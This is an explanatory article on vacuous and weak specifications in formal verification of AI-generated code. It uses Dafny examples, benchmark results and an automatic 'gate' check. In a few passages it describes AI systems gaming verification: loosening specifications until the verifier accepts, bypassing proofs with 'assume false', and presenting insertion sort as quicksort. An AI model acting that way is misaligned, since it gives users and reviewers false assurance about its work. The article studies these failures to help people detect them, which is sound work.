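# Vacuous specifications in the formal verification of AI-generated code

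## What a machine-checked proof says about a program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. A tool called a verifier checks this mechanically. Testing can expose faults only on the inputs tried, whereas a proof holds for every input that the specification covers. For decades, writing proofs took so much labour that formal verification was limited to a small number of critical programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. AI systems have since cut that labour steeply, and they often write the specification along with the program and the proof.

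A proof is only as informative as its specification. A specification is vacuous if every terminating program of the right type satisfies it, either because it applies to no input or because it puts no condition on the result. A verifier correctly accepts a program against such a specification, but the acceptance is no evidence that the program works. A weak specification rules out some wrong results but allows others. In both cases, the verifier reports success with the same message as for a specification that fully determines the program's results.

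### One function and its specification

The function below returns the largest element of a list of whole numbers. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
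    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the specification to certain inputs, here lists with at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which requires that the result `m` occur in the list and that no element exceed `m`. Without the requirement that `m` occur in the list, code that returned some enormous number would pass, and without the comparison, code could return any element.

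Write P(x) for the precondition on an input x, f(x) for what the code returns, and Q(x, f(x)) for the postcondition. The claim that the verifier checks is then:

**For every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.**

For the list [5, 3, 7], P is true, and Q is true only of 7. For the empty list, P is false, so the claim is true whatever the code does. Computer scientists usually write the claim as a "Hoare triple", {P} C {Q}, where C is the code. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written specifications, points out that because the claim has an if-then form, the triple holds for any program C when P is never true or Q is always true.

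The specification also stands in for the code wherever another part of the program calls the function. The official Dafny guide gives the example of a function `Abs` that correctly computes absolute values but whose postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. A programmer who calls `Abs(3)` and asserts that the answer is 3 gets an error, because Dafny uses the postcondition of `Abs` to check the caller and ignores the body. A body that always returned 0 would also meet that postcondition. The weakness in the specification shows up only when someone tries to prove something from it. Two more `ensures` lines, one for negative inputs and one for the rest, make the assertion provable.

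### How the proof comes about

Dafny translates the code and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, a program that searches for a proof without human guidance. The solver cannot try every possible number of rounds of a loop, so the programmer supplies loop invariants, conditions that hold when the loop begins and after each round. In `Largest`, the last invariant is that `m` is at least as large as everything examined so far. Once `i` reaches the end of the list, this invariant is the same as the second half of the postcondition. Some proofs also need a ghost variable, such as a counter of the steps an algorithm takes. It exists only for the proof, and the compiler leaves it out of the finished program.

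A reviewer can skip the invariants when working out what the proof established. The verifier checks them too, so a wrong invariant makes the proof fail rather than letting a bad program pass.

In a proof assistant, by contrast, a person or an AI system directs the proof step by step and the software checks each step. Five tools come up repeatedly in work on AI-generated code:

| Tool | What it is for |
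|---|---|
| Dafny | Writing programs in a purpose-built language, proving them with an automatic solver, and translating them into C#, Java, Python and other languages |
| Verus | Proving properties of programs in Rust, a mainstream language for systems software, with an automatic solver |
| F* with Pulse | Writing programs together with their proofs; Pulse extends F* to code that manipulates memory directly or runs several tasks at once |
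| Lean | Proving theorems, in mathematics or about programs, in a proof assistant that is also a programming language |
| Kani | Checking Rust code exhaustively within set limits, for example on the number of loop rounds, and beyond those limits where the programmer adds specifications |

### What else the verifier checks, and what the reader takes on trust

According to its guide, Dafny proves not only the postcondition but also that the program never reads outside an array, divides by zero or follows a null reference, and that it terminates, except in loops the programmer has exempted. `Largest` needs its precondition because of these checks. Without it, Dafny rejects the program because an empty list has no `a[0]` to read.

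The same checks run when a function has no postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified but Vacuous* that acceptance of such code still establishes that the program is well formed and terminates. These guarantees are useful, but a reader who sees "verified" next to a sorting routine probably assumes that the routine sorts, when the proof may show only that it stops without crashing.

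A machine-checked proof does not always show that a program terminates. The usual definition of a Hoare triple concerns only inputs on which the program halts, so a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition. Pulse worked this way until early 2026. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), Nik Swamy, who works on F* and Pulse at Microsoft Research, describes how the lack of a termination guarantee made AI-written code much harder to review, and how a colleague then added termination checks for loops.

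The proof also does not cover the verifier or the compiler that turns the verified program into one that runs, and either may contain bugs. According to Dafny's reference manual, a faithful translation is not always possible. For example, Dafny can reason about arrays of unlimited size, while some target languages cannot represent an array longer than the largest signed 32-bit integer. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people still have to examine the definitions in the specification and the mathematical model of the system. Some projects avoid trusting the compiler by proving properties of the compiled program directly, but they must then trust a model of the machine.

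### Requirement, specification and code

A verified program involves a requirement, a specification and code. The requirement is what the user wants, whether stated in ordinary language or only in the user's mind. The specification is a formal version of the requirement, and the code is what runs. The proof shows that the code satisfies the specification. It does not show that the specification matches the requirement, because a verifier cannot take an informal requirement as input.

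`Largest` already contains a small gap of this kind. The request "return the largest element of the list" doesn't specify what should happen when the list is empty, and the precondition excludes that case. A user who expected an error message or a zero would have reason to complain, even though the proof would still be valid.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Lahiri's example is a request for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has a precise specification and a program that provably meets it. Lahiri concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, which makes validating specifications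 the central bottleneck.

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) separates automated verification into three steps: generating a specification from the requirement, generating code that satisfies it, and generating the proof. Feedback from the verifier is enough to evaluate the code and the proof, provided the specification already captures what the user meant. No comparable feedback exists for evaluating the specification itself.

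### When one AI system writes the specification, the code and the proof

When experts wrote proofs by hand, the effort involved was some safeguard against trivial specifications. Keles observes that when people heard that seL4 or CompCert was verified, they assumed that its makers had not spent years proving something trivial, since their reputations depended on the work. Reviewers also examined these systems closely and other researchers built on them, though the systems still had bugs. Keles guesses, without a count, that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, compared with tenfold for software in general. For one verification project, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly known as Coq.

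Proofs are no longer the scarce part of verification, because AI can now write many of them. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) gave off-the-shelf language models ready-made specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, July 2026) reported that a general coding agent had proved, without expert help, every Coq lemma it was given, including all 318 in a project called reglang, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

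In Swamy's project, AI agents wrote all of the specifications, code and proofs. Swamy gave them a standard algorithms textbook and a one-line instruction to pick algorithms from it and implement them with proofs. Over about a month, with Swamy's prompting, they produced more than 100,000 lines covering around 50 algorithms and data structures. Somebody still had to audit the roughly 5,000 lines of specification, which is demanding because each specification makes sense only to a reader who understands the algorithm. Swamy found the quality of the specifications "highly variable" and warned that agents can prove things that nobody particularly wanted proved. After several rounds of criticism and revision, the agents did produce good specifications.

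When one system writes the specification, the code and the proof, the verifier's acceptance is weaker evidence that the code is correct. The system can respond to a rejection by loosening the specification until the existing code passes, whereas if somebody else had fixed the specification, it could only improve the code or the proof. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a process that repeats until the verifier accepts will sometimes end with a loosened specification. Wang and colleagues warn that systems which produce looser specifications can therefore look more successful.

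Another danger is that an AI system may misinterpret a request such as "remove duplicates", write the wrong specification, and then write code that matches it perfectly. Some evidence suggests that self-written specifications add little. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that pairs realistic programming tasks with formal verification, reports that agents solved no more tasks when they wrote a specification and verified their code against it than when they worked unaided. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. The agents could evidently use a good specification, so the difficulty seems to be writing one. For the same reason, *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which tests AI systems on 400 problems where they write their own specifications, scores both whether the specification covers the requirement and whether the code verifies.

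### Vacuous specifications and bypassed proofs

A vacuous specification is easy to confuse with a bypassed proof, in which an unproved assumption takes the place of an argument. Suppose that an AI system replaces the body of `Largest` with these two statements:

```
m := 0;
assume {:axiom} false;
```

An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. Anything follows from a falsehood, so the verifier accepts both `ensures` lines even though the code returns 0 for every list. The specification is as strong as before, but the proof is missing. This differs from a vacuous specification, where the proof is complete but establishes nothing of substance.

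The distinction matters in practice because tools can list bypassed proofs. The command `dafny audit` reports `assume` statements, declarations marked as axioms, declarations that the verifier is set to skip, and functions that have a postcondition but no body. It also reports specifications attached to code in other languages, which Dafny has to assume are correct. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* describes the equivalents for Rust, chiefly `assume` and the attribute `external_body`, which makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking its code. In Lean, an author can use `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The Lean language reference recommends the command `#print axioms`, which shows whether a theorem, or any theorem it depends on, uses `sorry`. A finished proof should depend on no axioms beyond the three standard ones. Each entry on these lists needs a justification,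 but not every entry is a fault, since a program that calls an outside library has to assume something about it.

Bursuc and colleagues faced both problems and needed a different method for each. To catch bypassed proofs, they automatically screened the models' answers for known patterns, including tricks they had seen models use during the experiments. For specifications that an AI system had translated from one language to another, they asked a language model to compare each translation with its source, and then read a random sample themselves. In that sample they found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost content in translation, and in others the human authors had left something out.

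No list of assumptions would have exposed those. If one deletes the two `ensures` lines from `Largest` and changes its body to return 0, the program contains no `assume`, axiom or missing body. Dafny verifies it, and `dafny audit` reports no findings.

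## How a specification comes to constrain nothing

A verifier checks that the result f(x) satisfies the postcondition for every permitted input. A specification is vacuous if every other possible result would satisfy the postcondition too. With y standing for any value of the result's type, the condition is:

**For all x and y, P(x) implies Q(x, y).**

Every terminating program of the right type then meets the specification. Such a program returns some value f(x) for each input x, and because the statement holds for every y, it holds when y is f(x), which is what the verifier checks. The converse is also true. If a specification is not vacuous, some permitted input has a possible result y₀ that makes Q false, so a program that returns y₀ for every input fails to meet the specification.

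For code that changes memory instead of returning a value, y is the final contents of the memory. An automatic solver may still need a hint to verify a program against a vacuous specification, because a statement can be true in every case and still be hard to prove.

### Vacuous, partly vacuous and weak specifications

A specification can restrict the code's results for some inputs but not for others. An input is unconstrained if the specification accepts every possible result for it, either because the precondition excludes the input or because the postcondition is true whatever the code returns.

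| Term | Meaning | Example for a sorting function |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | Every input is unconstrained | There is no postcondition |
| Partly vacuous | Some inputs that the requirement covers are unconstrained, and others are not | The precondition excludes lists with repeated elements |
| Weak | The specification constrains every input that the requirement covers, but accepts a wrong result for at least one | The postcondition requires only that the result be in order |

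A partly vacuous specification may fully determine the result on the inputs it constrains. A proof that code meets it is then strong evidence about those inputs and no evidence about the rest. A proof that code meets a weak specification is some evidence about every input, though perhaps not much.

Whether an unconstrained input matters depends on the requirement. `Largest`, which leaves the empty list unconstrained, is partly vacuous only if the user expected an answer for that input.

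Partial vacuity can affect a single input or nearly all of them. Both extremes occur in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean with human-written specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI systems to audit these specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them. The CLEVER team accepted the findings. One specification applies only to non-empty strings, so it accepts any result for the empty string. In another, for a task that computes an area, missing parentheses leave the result unconstrained whenever the input `a` is not zero.

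Whether a specification is weak or vacuous also depends on the type of the result. Vempaty and colleagues give an example in which the specification of a maximum requires only that the result not be negative, so it accepts 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. If the result has type `int`, the specification is weak, because it still rejects −1. If the result has type `nat`, Dafny's type for whole numbers from 0 upwards, the specification rejects nothing and is vacuous. A type can also constrain a function that has no postcondition. In F*, for example, a programmer can define a result type that contains only sorted lists.

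Some weak specifications contain several true and useful conditions, but none that relates the result to what the user asked for. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls these "shell-only" contracts. They may limit which memory the code can change, rule out null pointers or give a range for the result. A sorting routine with such a contract could be safe to run and still leave the list in the wrong order. Of the 298 C programs that the paper's system generated and verified in its main runs, 17 had a shell-only contract.

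### Counting the results for one list

Sorting [3, 1, 2] shows how much each condition contributes. If we consider only results with three elements, each of them 1, 2 or 3, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible lists, and only [1, 2, 3] is correct.

The usual specification of sorting has two conditions, which F*'s *On Abstraction & Rubrics* gives in describing the sorting routines from Swamy's textbook project. The output must be sorted, meaning that for any positions i ≤ j, the element at i is no larger than the element at j. It must also be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements, each the same number of times.

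| Postcondition | Results accepted, out of 27 | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27 | Return the input unchanged: [3, 1, 2] |
| The result is sorted | 10 | Copy the first element over all the others: [3, 3, 3] |
| The result is a permutation of the input | 6 | Return the input unchanged: [3, 1, 2] |
| The result is sorted and a permutation of the input | 1 | None |

The ten sorted lists are [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2], [1, 1, 3], [1, 2, 2], [1, 2, 3], [1, 3, 3], [2, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3], [2, 3, 3] and [3, 3, 3]. Requiring the result to be sorted therefore excludes 17 of the 26 wrong results. A program can still destroy the user's data and pass by returning one of the other nine.

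A count of one for a single input list does not prove that a specification determines the result in general. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, Sergey (2026) considers a plausible postcondition that the result is in ascending order and contains every element of the input. Among the 27 lists above, only [1, 2, 3] qualifies. But the postcondition does not limit the length, so it also accepts [1, 2, 3, 10], as Sergey points out. Even if the length were fixed at three, [1, 1, 2], [1, 2, 2] and [1, 2, 3] would all pass for the input [2, 1, 2], because the postcondition ignores how often each element occurs.

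### Specifications that accept every program

The plainest vacuous specification has no postcondition. Dafny treats the missing line as `ensures true`, so a function called `Sort` can return its input unchanged:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
{ r := a; }
```

A postcondition may also be present but true of every result. No list has a negative length, so the next version can return an empty list:

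```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures |r| >= 0
{ r := []; }
```

This fault is harder to notice when the condition has a name. Programmers often define a predicate, a named condition that specifications can refer to, and Vempaty and colleagues point out that the body of a predicate can simply be `true`. A line such as `ensures IsSortOf(a, r)` would then constrain nothing, but the reader would have to look up the definition to find out.

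The predicate can also be correct and have no effect because the function never refers to it:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(a: seq<int>, m: int)
{ m in a && forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m }

method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
{ m := 0; }
```

`MaxCorrect` contains the same two conditions as the original `Largest`. A reviewer who reads only the definitions would find nothing wrong with them. But the method has no `ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)`, so the verifier never checks the result against the predicate.

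Errors in the logic can have the same effect. In the next example, the author wants the absolute value of x and writes one condition for each case, but joins them with "or" (`||`) instead of "and" (`&&`):

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures (x >= 0 ==> y == x) || (x < 0 ==> y == -x)
{ y := 7; }
```

An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose a specification joins two such statements with "or", one constraining the output y when x is at least zero and the other when x is below zero. For x = 5, the second statement is true because 5 is not below zero, and for x = −5, the first is true because −5 is not at least zero. Every input makes one of the two statements true whatever y is, so the program can always return 7. Sosso and colleagues found a CLEVER specification that joins its cases this way. In another, using "or" instead of "and" cancels the requirement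 that the result be the longest element of a list.

A "there exists" condition is empty if something always satisfies it. The following method should cut a list into two parts that join up to give the original:

```
method Split(a: seq<int>) returns (l: seq<int>, r: seq<int>)
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k <= |a| && a == a[..k] + a[k..]
{ assert a == a[..0] + a[0..]; l, r := [], []; }
```

In Dafny, `a[..k]` is the first k elements of the list and `a[k..]` is the rest. The postcondition requires only that some cutting point k exist, which is true of every list because k = 0 works. It does not mention `l` or `r`, so the method can return two empty lists. The `assert` line is a legitimate proof step that gives the verifier k = 0 as an example. The postcondition should have required that `l` equal `a[..k]` and `r` equal `a[k..]`. One of the trivial cases that Sosso and colleagues describe is a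 condition that some fraction v exist with |v − n| = 0, which v = n always satisfies.

The fault can also lie in the precondition. One mistyped character turns "the list has at least one element" into a condition that no list meets:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| < 0
  ensures m in a && forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{ m := 0; }
```

The postcondition is as strong as before, so a reader who focuses on it will be satisfied with the specification. A verified function calling this one would have to prove that the list it passes has negative length, and the failed proof would expose the mistake. There is no such warning if only unverified code calls the function.

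Several preconditions can be reasonable individually but contradict one another. Suppose that x is the largest element of a list and the method should find its position:

```
method IndexOfLargest(a: seq<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires x in a
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] < x
  ensures 0 <= i < |a| && a[i] == x
{ i := -1; }
```

The first line requires x to occur in the list, and the second requires every element to be smaller than x. Together they require x to be smaller than itself, so the method can return −1, which is not a position in any list. Writing `<=` in the second line would fix the problem. One CLEVER specification has contradictory conditions on a length, again because of missing parentheses, so every program satisfies it.

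A precondition that excludes only some of the intended inputs makes a specification partly vacuous. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) shows a draft specification for testing whether an array could have come from sorting some numbers and then rotating them (moving a block from one end to the other). The precondition requires more than one element, although the task doesn't exclude shorter arrays. A program could therefore give either answer for a one-element array and still meet the specification.

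### Conditions that the code can avoid

Many functions return a flag to report whether they succeeded, and their specifications often guarantee a correct result only if the flag is true:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (ok: bool, r: seq<int>)
  ensures ok ==> Sorted(r) && multiset(r) == multiset(a)
{ ok, r := false, []; }
```

`Sorted` is defined correctly elsewhere, and the multiset comparison is how Dafny code requires the output to be a permutation of the input. This specification is weak but not vacuous, since it rejects a program that sets `ok` to true and returns the wrong list. But a program that always reports failure also satisfies it, so the proof does not show that the function can sort anything.

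A specification for a program that returns true or false can have the same weakness without a separate flag. The draft by Feng and colleagues also has a postcondition that if the result is true, the array is a rotation of a sorted one. For [1, 2, 3] the correct result is true, but a program that returns false still passes because the postcondition restricts only true results. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" removes the gap. Two of CLEVER's specifications also have conditions in only one direction. One accepts a program that always returns "YES", and the other accepts a program that always returns false.

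In each of these specifications, the left side of an implication depends on the result. Code can therefore satisfy the implication by returning a result that makes the left side false, without meeting the condition on the right. This is impossible when the left side depends only on the input, as in "if x is negative, the result is −x".

Conditions on every element of a result can be avoidable too. Consider a function that should select the even numbers from a list:

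```
method Evens(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall v :: v in r ==> v in a && v % 2 == 0
{ r := []; }
```

Suppose a function should return the even numbers in a list, but its specification requires only that every number in the result be even and come from the list. An empty result satisfies this specification because it contains no numbers to check. One of CLEVER's specifications accepts an empty result for the same reason. The even-number specification must also require every even number in the list to appear in the result and, if repeats matter, specify how often each one appears.

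A flag is still appropriate for operations that can really fail, provided the specification also states when they must succeed. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) found that the AI-written specifications in Swamy's textbook project initially lacked such a condition for a hash table, so its insert operation could always report failure.

### A missing pair of parentheses

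Logical notation has an order of operations, as arithmetic does. In both Dafny and Lean, "and" binds more tightly than "implies", so "A and B implies C" means "(A and B) implies C".

Suppose that a function should return the first n square numbers, starting from 0. The author has in mind that the length is n and that, for every position i below n, the element at i is i²:

```
method Squares(n: nat) returns (r: seq<int>)
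  ensures forall i :: |r| == n && 0 <= i < n ==> r[i] == i * i
{ r := []; }
```

Read from left to right, the postcondition seems to match. But the verifier groups "length is n" with "i is below n" and puts both on the left side of the implication. The length is no longer something the result must have. It has become a condition for checking the elements at all. For n = 3, the two groupings compare as follows:

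| Result | Intended: length is 3, and (i is below 3 implies element i is i²) | Actual: (length is 3 and i is below 3) implies element i is i² |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1, 4] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [0, 1, 5] | Rejected, because element 2 is not 4 | Rejected, because element 2 is not 4 |
| [9, 9] | Rejected, because the length is 2 | Accepted, because the left side is false for every i |
| [] | Rejected, because the length is 0 | Accepted, because the left side is false for every i |

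A result of the wrong length passes regardless of its contents. Of the 40 lists of at most three elements drawn from 0, 1 and 4, the intended condition accepts only the correct one. The actual condition accepts that list and all 13 shorter ones.

When n = 0, every list passes, because no position i is below 0 and the left side of the implication is false even for a result of the right length. The specification is partly vacuous because it leaves n = 0 unconstrained, while for each larger n it accepts some wrong results and rejects others. Adding parentheses after `&&` would correct it, but giving the length its own line, `ensures |r| == n`, is clearer because the length cannot become part of an implication there.

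CLEVER contains similar mistakes. In one task, the program should swap upper-case and lower-case letters, but because of missing parentheses, the specification accepts a program that returns its input unchanged. In another, the specification accepts a program that always returns −1.

Missing parentheses can also make a specification too strict. Sosso and colleagues found a specification that no program could satisfy when the input `b` was empty. People usually notice such an error because correct code fails to verify. An error that loosens the specification causes no such failure, because it makes verification easier.

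The audit provides some evidence of this difference. Sosso and colleagues counted 17 flawed entries with types of error that normally loosen a specification. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved it correct for 13 of those, compared with 21 of the other 64 flawed entries. The comparison is rough because the researchers used the type of error to infer whether it loosened the specification and did not judge each entry separately.

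People wrote the CLEVER specifications, and most of the errors in them were mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean. Claude rarely made such mistakes when it wrote specifications for the same tasks, and its faulty specifications more often left out a constraint. Reviewers of AI-written specifications should therefore expect omissions that checking the notation would not reveal.

### Specifications that repeat the code

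A specification can determine the result completely and still be poor evidence that the code is right. Sergey gives the example of a sorting specification that requires the output to be whatever merge sort, a particular sorting algorithm, produces from the input. Like "sorted and a permutation", this specification allows only one result for each list, such as [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2]. But if the code is also merge sort, it contains the same reasoning as the specification, including any mistakes.

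A version of `Largest` shows how an error survives:

```
function Max(a: seq<int>): int
{ if |a| == 0 then 0
  else if a[0] > Max(a[1..]) then a[0] else Max(a[1..]) }

method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures m == Max(a)
{ m := Max(a); }
```

`Max` returns the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest, and it treats the maximum of an empty list as 0. For [5, 3, 7] it correctly gives 7. For [−5, −3, −7] it gives 0, because 0 is greater than every element. The specification accepts 0 and rejects −3, the correct answer. It counts as weak because it accepts a wrong result, even though it allows only one result for each list. The proof is immediate because both sides of the equation are the same expression.

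An AI system that writes the specification after the code can easily produce a specification like this. It refers to the result, has no contradictory conditions and excludes almost every possible result, so it would pass a check for vacuity alone. To find the error, somebody has to compare `Max` with the requirement, for example by working out what it returns for a list of negative numbers.

A specification can usefully define the correct result by a calculation. Feng and colleagues show a program that tests whether a number is prime, with a specification that counts the number's divisors and requires exactly two. Counting every divisor is slow but easy to compare with the ordinary definition of a prime. The program is faster because it stops looking for divisors at the square root of the number. The proof establishes that stopping early never changes the answer, which is not obvious from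 the program or the specification. If the program had also counted every divisor, the proof would have added little.

Repeating an algorithm in the specification can also exclude correct programs. Suppose a user wants to sort customer records by age and has no preference about the order of customers of the same age. Merge sort normally keeps those customers in their original order, so a specification that required its exact output would reject sorting methods that arrange them differently. A specification that required only that the output be sorted by age and be a permutation of the input would accept those methods too.

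That freedom is a problem when the user did ask for a particular algorithm. F*'s tutorial gives a single specification for insertion sort, merge sort, heapsort and quicksort, with a limit on the number of comparisons. Insertion sort and quicksort have the same worst-case limit, n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n elements, so the specification cannot distinguish them. The tutorial warns that AI agents sometimes write insertion sort and present it as quicksort, and the only remedy it offers is to review the code itself.

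## Checking that a postcondition exists and refers to the requirement

The easiest first step in judging a verified program is to list what the verifier proved about it. For each function that users will call, the reviewer copies the precondition and postcondition and replaces every named condition with its definition. For the original `Largest`, this gives one condition on the input and two on the result. For the version that defines `MaxCorrect` but never refers to it, the postcondition entry is blank. The reviewer can stop there, because Dafny has proved nothing about the result except that it is a whole number.

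Neither `dafny verify` nor `dafny audit` flags the blank entry. A reviewer can check one function by eye, but a system that generates thousands needs an automatic check.

Vempaty and colleagues wrote such a check after finding the problem in their own work. Their company, Emergence AI, built VCG, a pipeline that takes a request in ordinary language, writes and proves a program in Dafny, and translates it into Python or Rust. Before launch, they audited components that Dafny had accepted and found that in about 27% of them, no postcondition referred to any condition the specification defined. In one example, the specification contained a predicate called `ComputeXCorrect`, but the method's only postcondition was that the result not be negative, so code that always returned 0 passed.

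Emergence AI's *VCG*, a description of the pipeline for a general audience, treats the components in the 27% as proved against something trivial. In the paper, Vempaty and colleagues say only that the reference to the requirement was missing, and that nobody has separately judged how many of the specifications were vacuous. The paper's reading is safer, because a postcondition can be informative without referring to the requirement.

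### Acceptance, reference and fidelity

Vempaty and colleagues argue that the word "verified" runs together three properties, which they measure separately:

| Measure | Question | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier acceptance | Is the proof valid? | Run `dafny verify` |
| Reference to a specification | Does a postcondition refer to something the specification defines? | Run an automatic check, the "gate" |
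| Fidelity to the requirement | Does the specification describe what the user wanted? | Run hidden tests on the code, or test the postcondition on right and wrong results |

They apply the measures in this order, each to the programs that passed the one before. A program can fail the second measure and still have an excellent specification, so the properties don't build on one another. Many published evaluations report only acceptance, and Vempaty and colleagues ask researchers to add at least one of the other two measures.

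### How the gate works

The gate is for Dafny projects that keep the specification and the code in separate files. It accepts a method if:

**The method has at least one postcondition, and at least one of its postconditions names a predicate or function that the specification file defines.**

The gate needs no solver. It works on the syntax tree, the structured form of a program that a parser produces, in three steps:

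1. Parse the code file and collect each method's postconditions. Reject any method that has none.
2. Find the matching specification file and every file that it includes. List the predicates and functions that they define at the top level.
3. Go through the names in each postcondition. Accept the method as soon as one of them matches an entry on the list.

A name with a module prefix, such as `Spec.MaxCorrect`, counts as a match, but a variable bound by a "for all" or "there exists" does not. If a function appears in both files, only the definition in the specification file counts. The whole procedure takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

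Only one postcondition needs to contain a reference, because a method may have a main postcondition that refers to a predicate and minor ones, such as a limit on length, that don't. A rule that every postcondition must contain a reference would reject such methods. It would also accept a method with no postconditions, unless a separate rule required at least one, because any claim about every member of an empty collection is true.

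The gate looks only at names, so its verdict can differ from the truth in both directions. The table applies it to examples from earlier sections, assuming that the specification file defines `MaxCorrect`, `IsSortOf` and `Max`:

| Specification | What it requires of the result | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| `Largest` with no postcondition | Nothing | Rejects |
| `Sort` with `ensures \|r\| >= 0` | Nothing | Rejects |
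| The original `Largest`, with both conditions written out | Exactly the right result | Rejects |
| `Sort` with `ensures IsSortOf(a, r)`, where the body of `IsSortOf` is `true` | Nothing | Accepts |
| `Largest` with `requires \|a\| < 0` and `ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)` | Nothing, because no list meets the precondition | Accepts |
| `Largest` with `ensures m == Max(a)`, where `Max` is wrong for lists of negative numbers | The wrong result for some lists | Accepts |

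The original `Largest` fails the gate because its postcondition is written in the method itself. Moving the two conditions into a predicate in the specification file would make it pass without changing what Dafny proves. A team that adopts the gate therefore adopts a convention about where specifications go, and a rejection may mean only that someone broke the convention.

Acceptance doesn't even guarantee that the postcondition mentions the result. For example, `ensures MaxCorrect([7], 7)` uses the right predicate but only states a fact about the list [7], so the method could return any number.

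### Li and colleagues' pipeline

Vempaty and colleagues applied the gate to programs from an earlier design to see how much difference it makes. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) describes that design, a chatbot that writes Python by way of Dafny without showing the user any Dafny. A language model turns the user's request into a Dafny specification and describes the specification to the user in ordinary language. Once the user agrees, the model writes code and a proof, revising both until Dafny accepts them. Dafny's compiler then translates the result into Python.

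In their demonstration, the user asked for a number sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, but mistyped the rule, so the fourth term depended on a term that doesn't exist. The model invented a value for the fourth term, which made Dafny accept the definition, and mentioned the addition in its summary. The user read the summary, noticed the typing error and corrected it. The final specification had a postcondition, `ensures result == fibfibFunc(n)`, where `fibfibFunc` defines the sequence in the most direct way. With that function in a specification file, the program would pass the gate.

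The prompt that Li and colleagues gave the model contains a different kind of example. It asks for the position of the first 13 in a list, and the Dafny version has no postcondition. The user's test cases appear in a separate `Main` method as `expect` statements. A simplified version, with a wrong body filled in, looks like this:

```
method FirstThirteen(a: seq<int>) returns (i: int)
{ i := -1; }

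method Main()
{
  var i := FirstThirteen([1, 13, 5]);
  expect i == 1;
}
```

According to Dafny's manual, the verifier assumes that an `expect` condition is true, and the compiled program checks it at run time. Dafny therefore verifies this file, although the program stops with an error when run. The manual's list of what `dafny audit` reports also omits `expect` statements. If `assert` replaced `expect`, Dafny would reject the file even with a correct body, because there is no postcondition from which to prove the assertion.

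### What the gate found

Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt this pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7, copying the example from the original prompt word for word. They ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of Python tasks. HumanEval consists of short exercises, and the problems in LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench v6 resemble those in job interviews and programming contests.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
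|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs that passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

(For LiveCodeBench, the paper's headline figure for postconditions is 10.61%, because its count leaves out 26 programs that failed at a later stage.)

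Of the verified HumanEval programs, 1,539 (94.7%) had no postcondition at all, so Dafny had proved nothing about their results beyond the type. On the two harder collections, the share without a postcondition was about 90%. Another 55 HumanEval programs (3.4%) had a postcondition that named nothing from a specification file. The study did not assess these postconditions, and some may have been as good as the one in `Largest`, so the data do not show that 98% of the verified programs had vacuous specifications.

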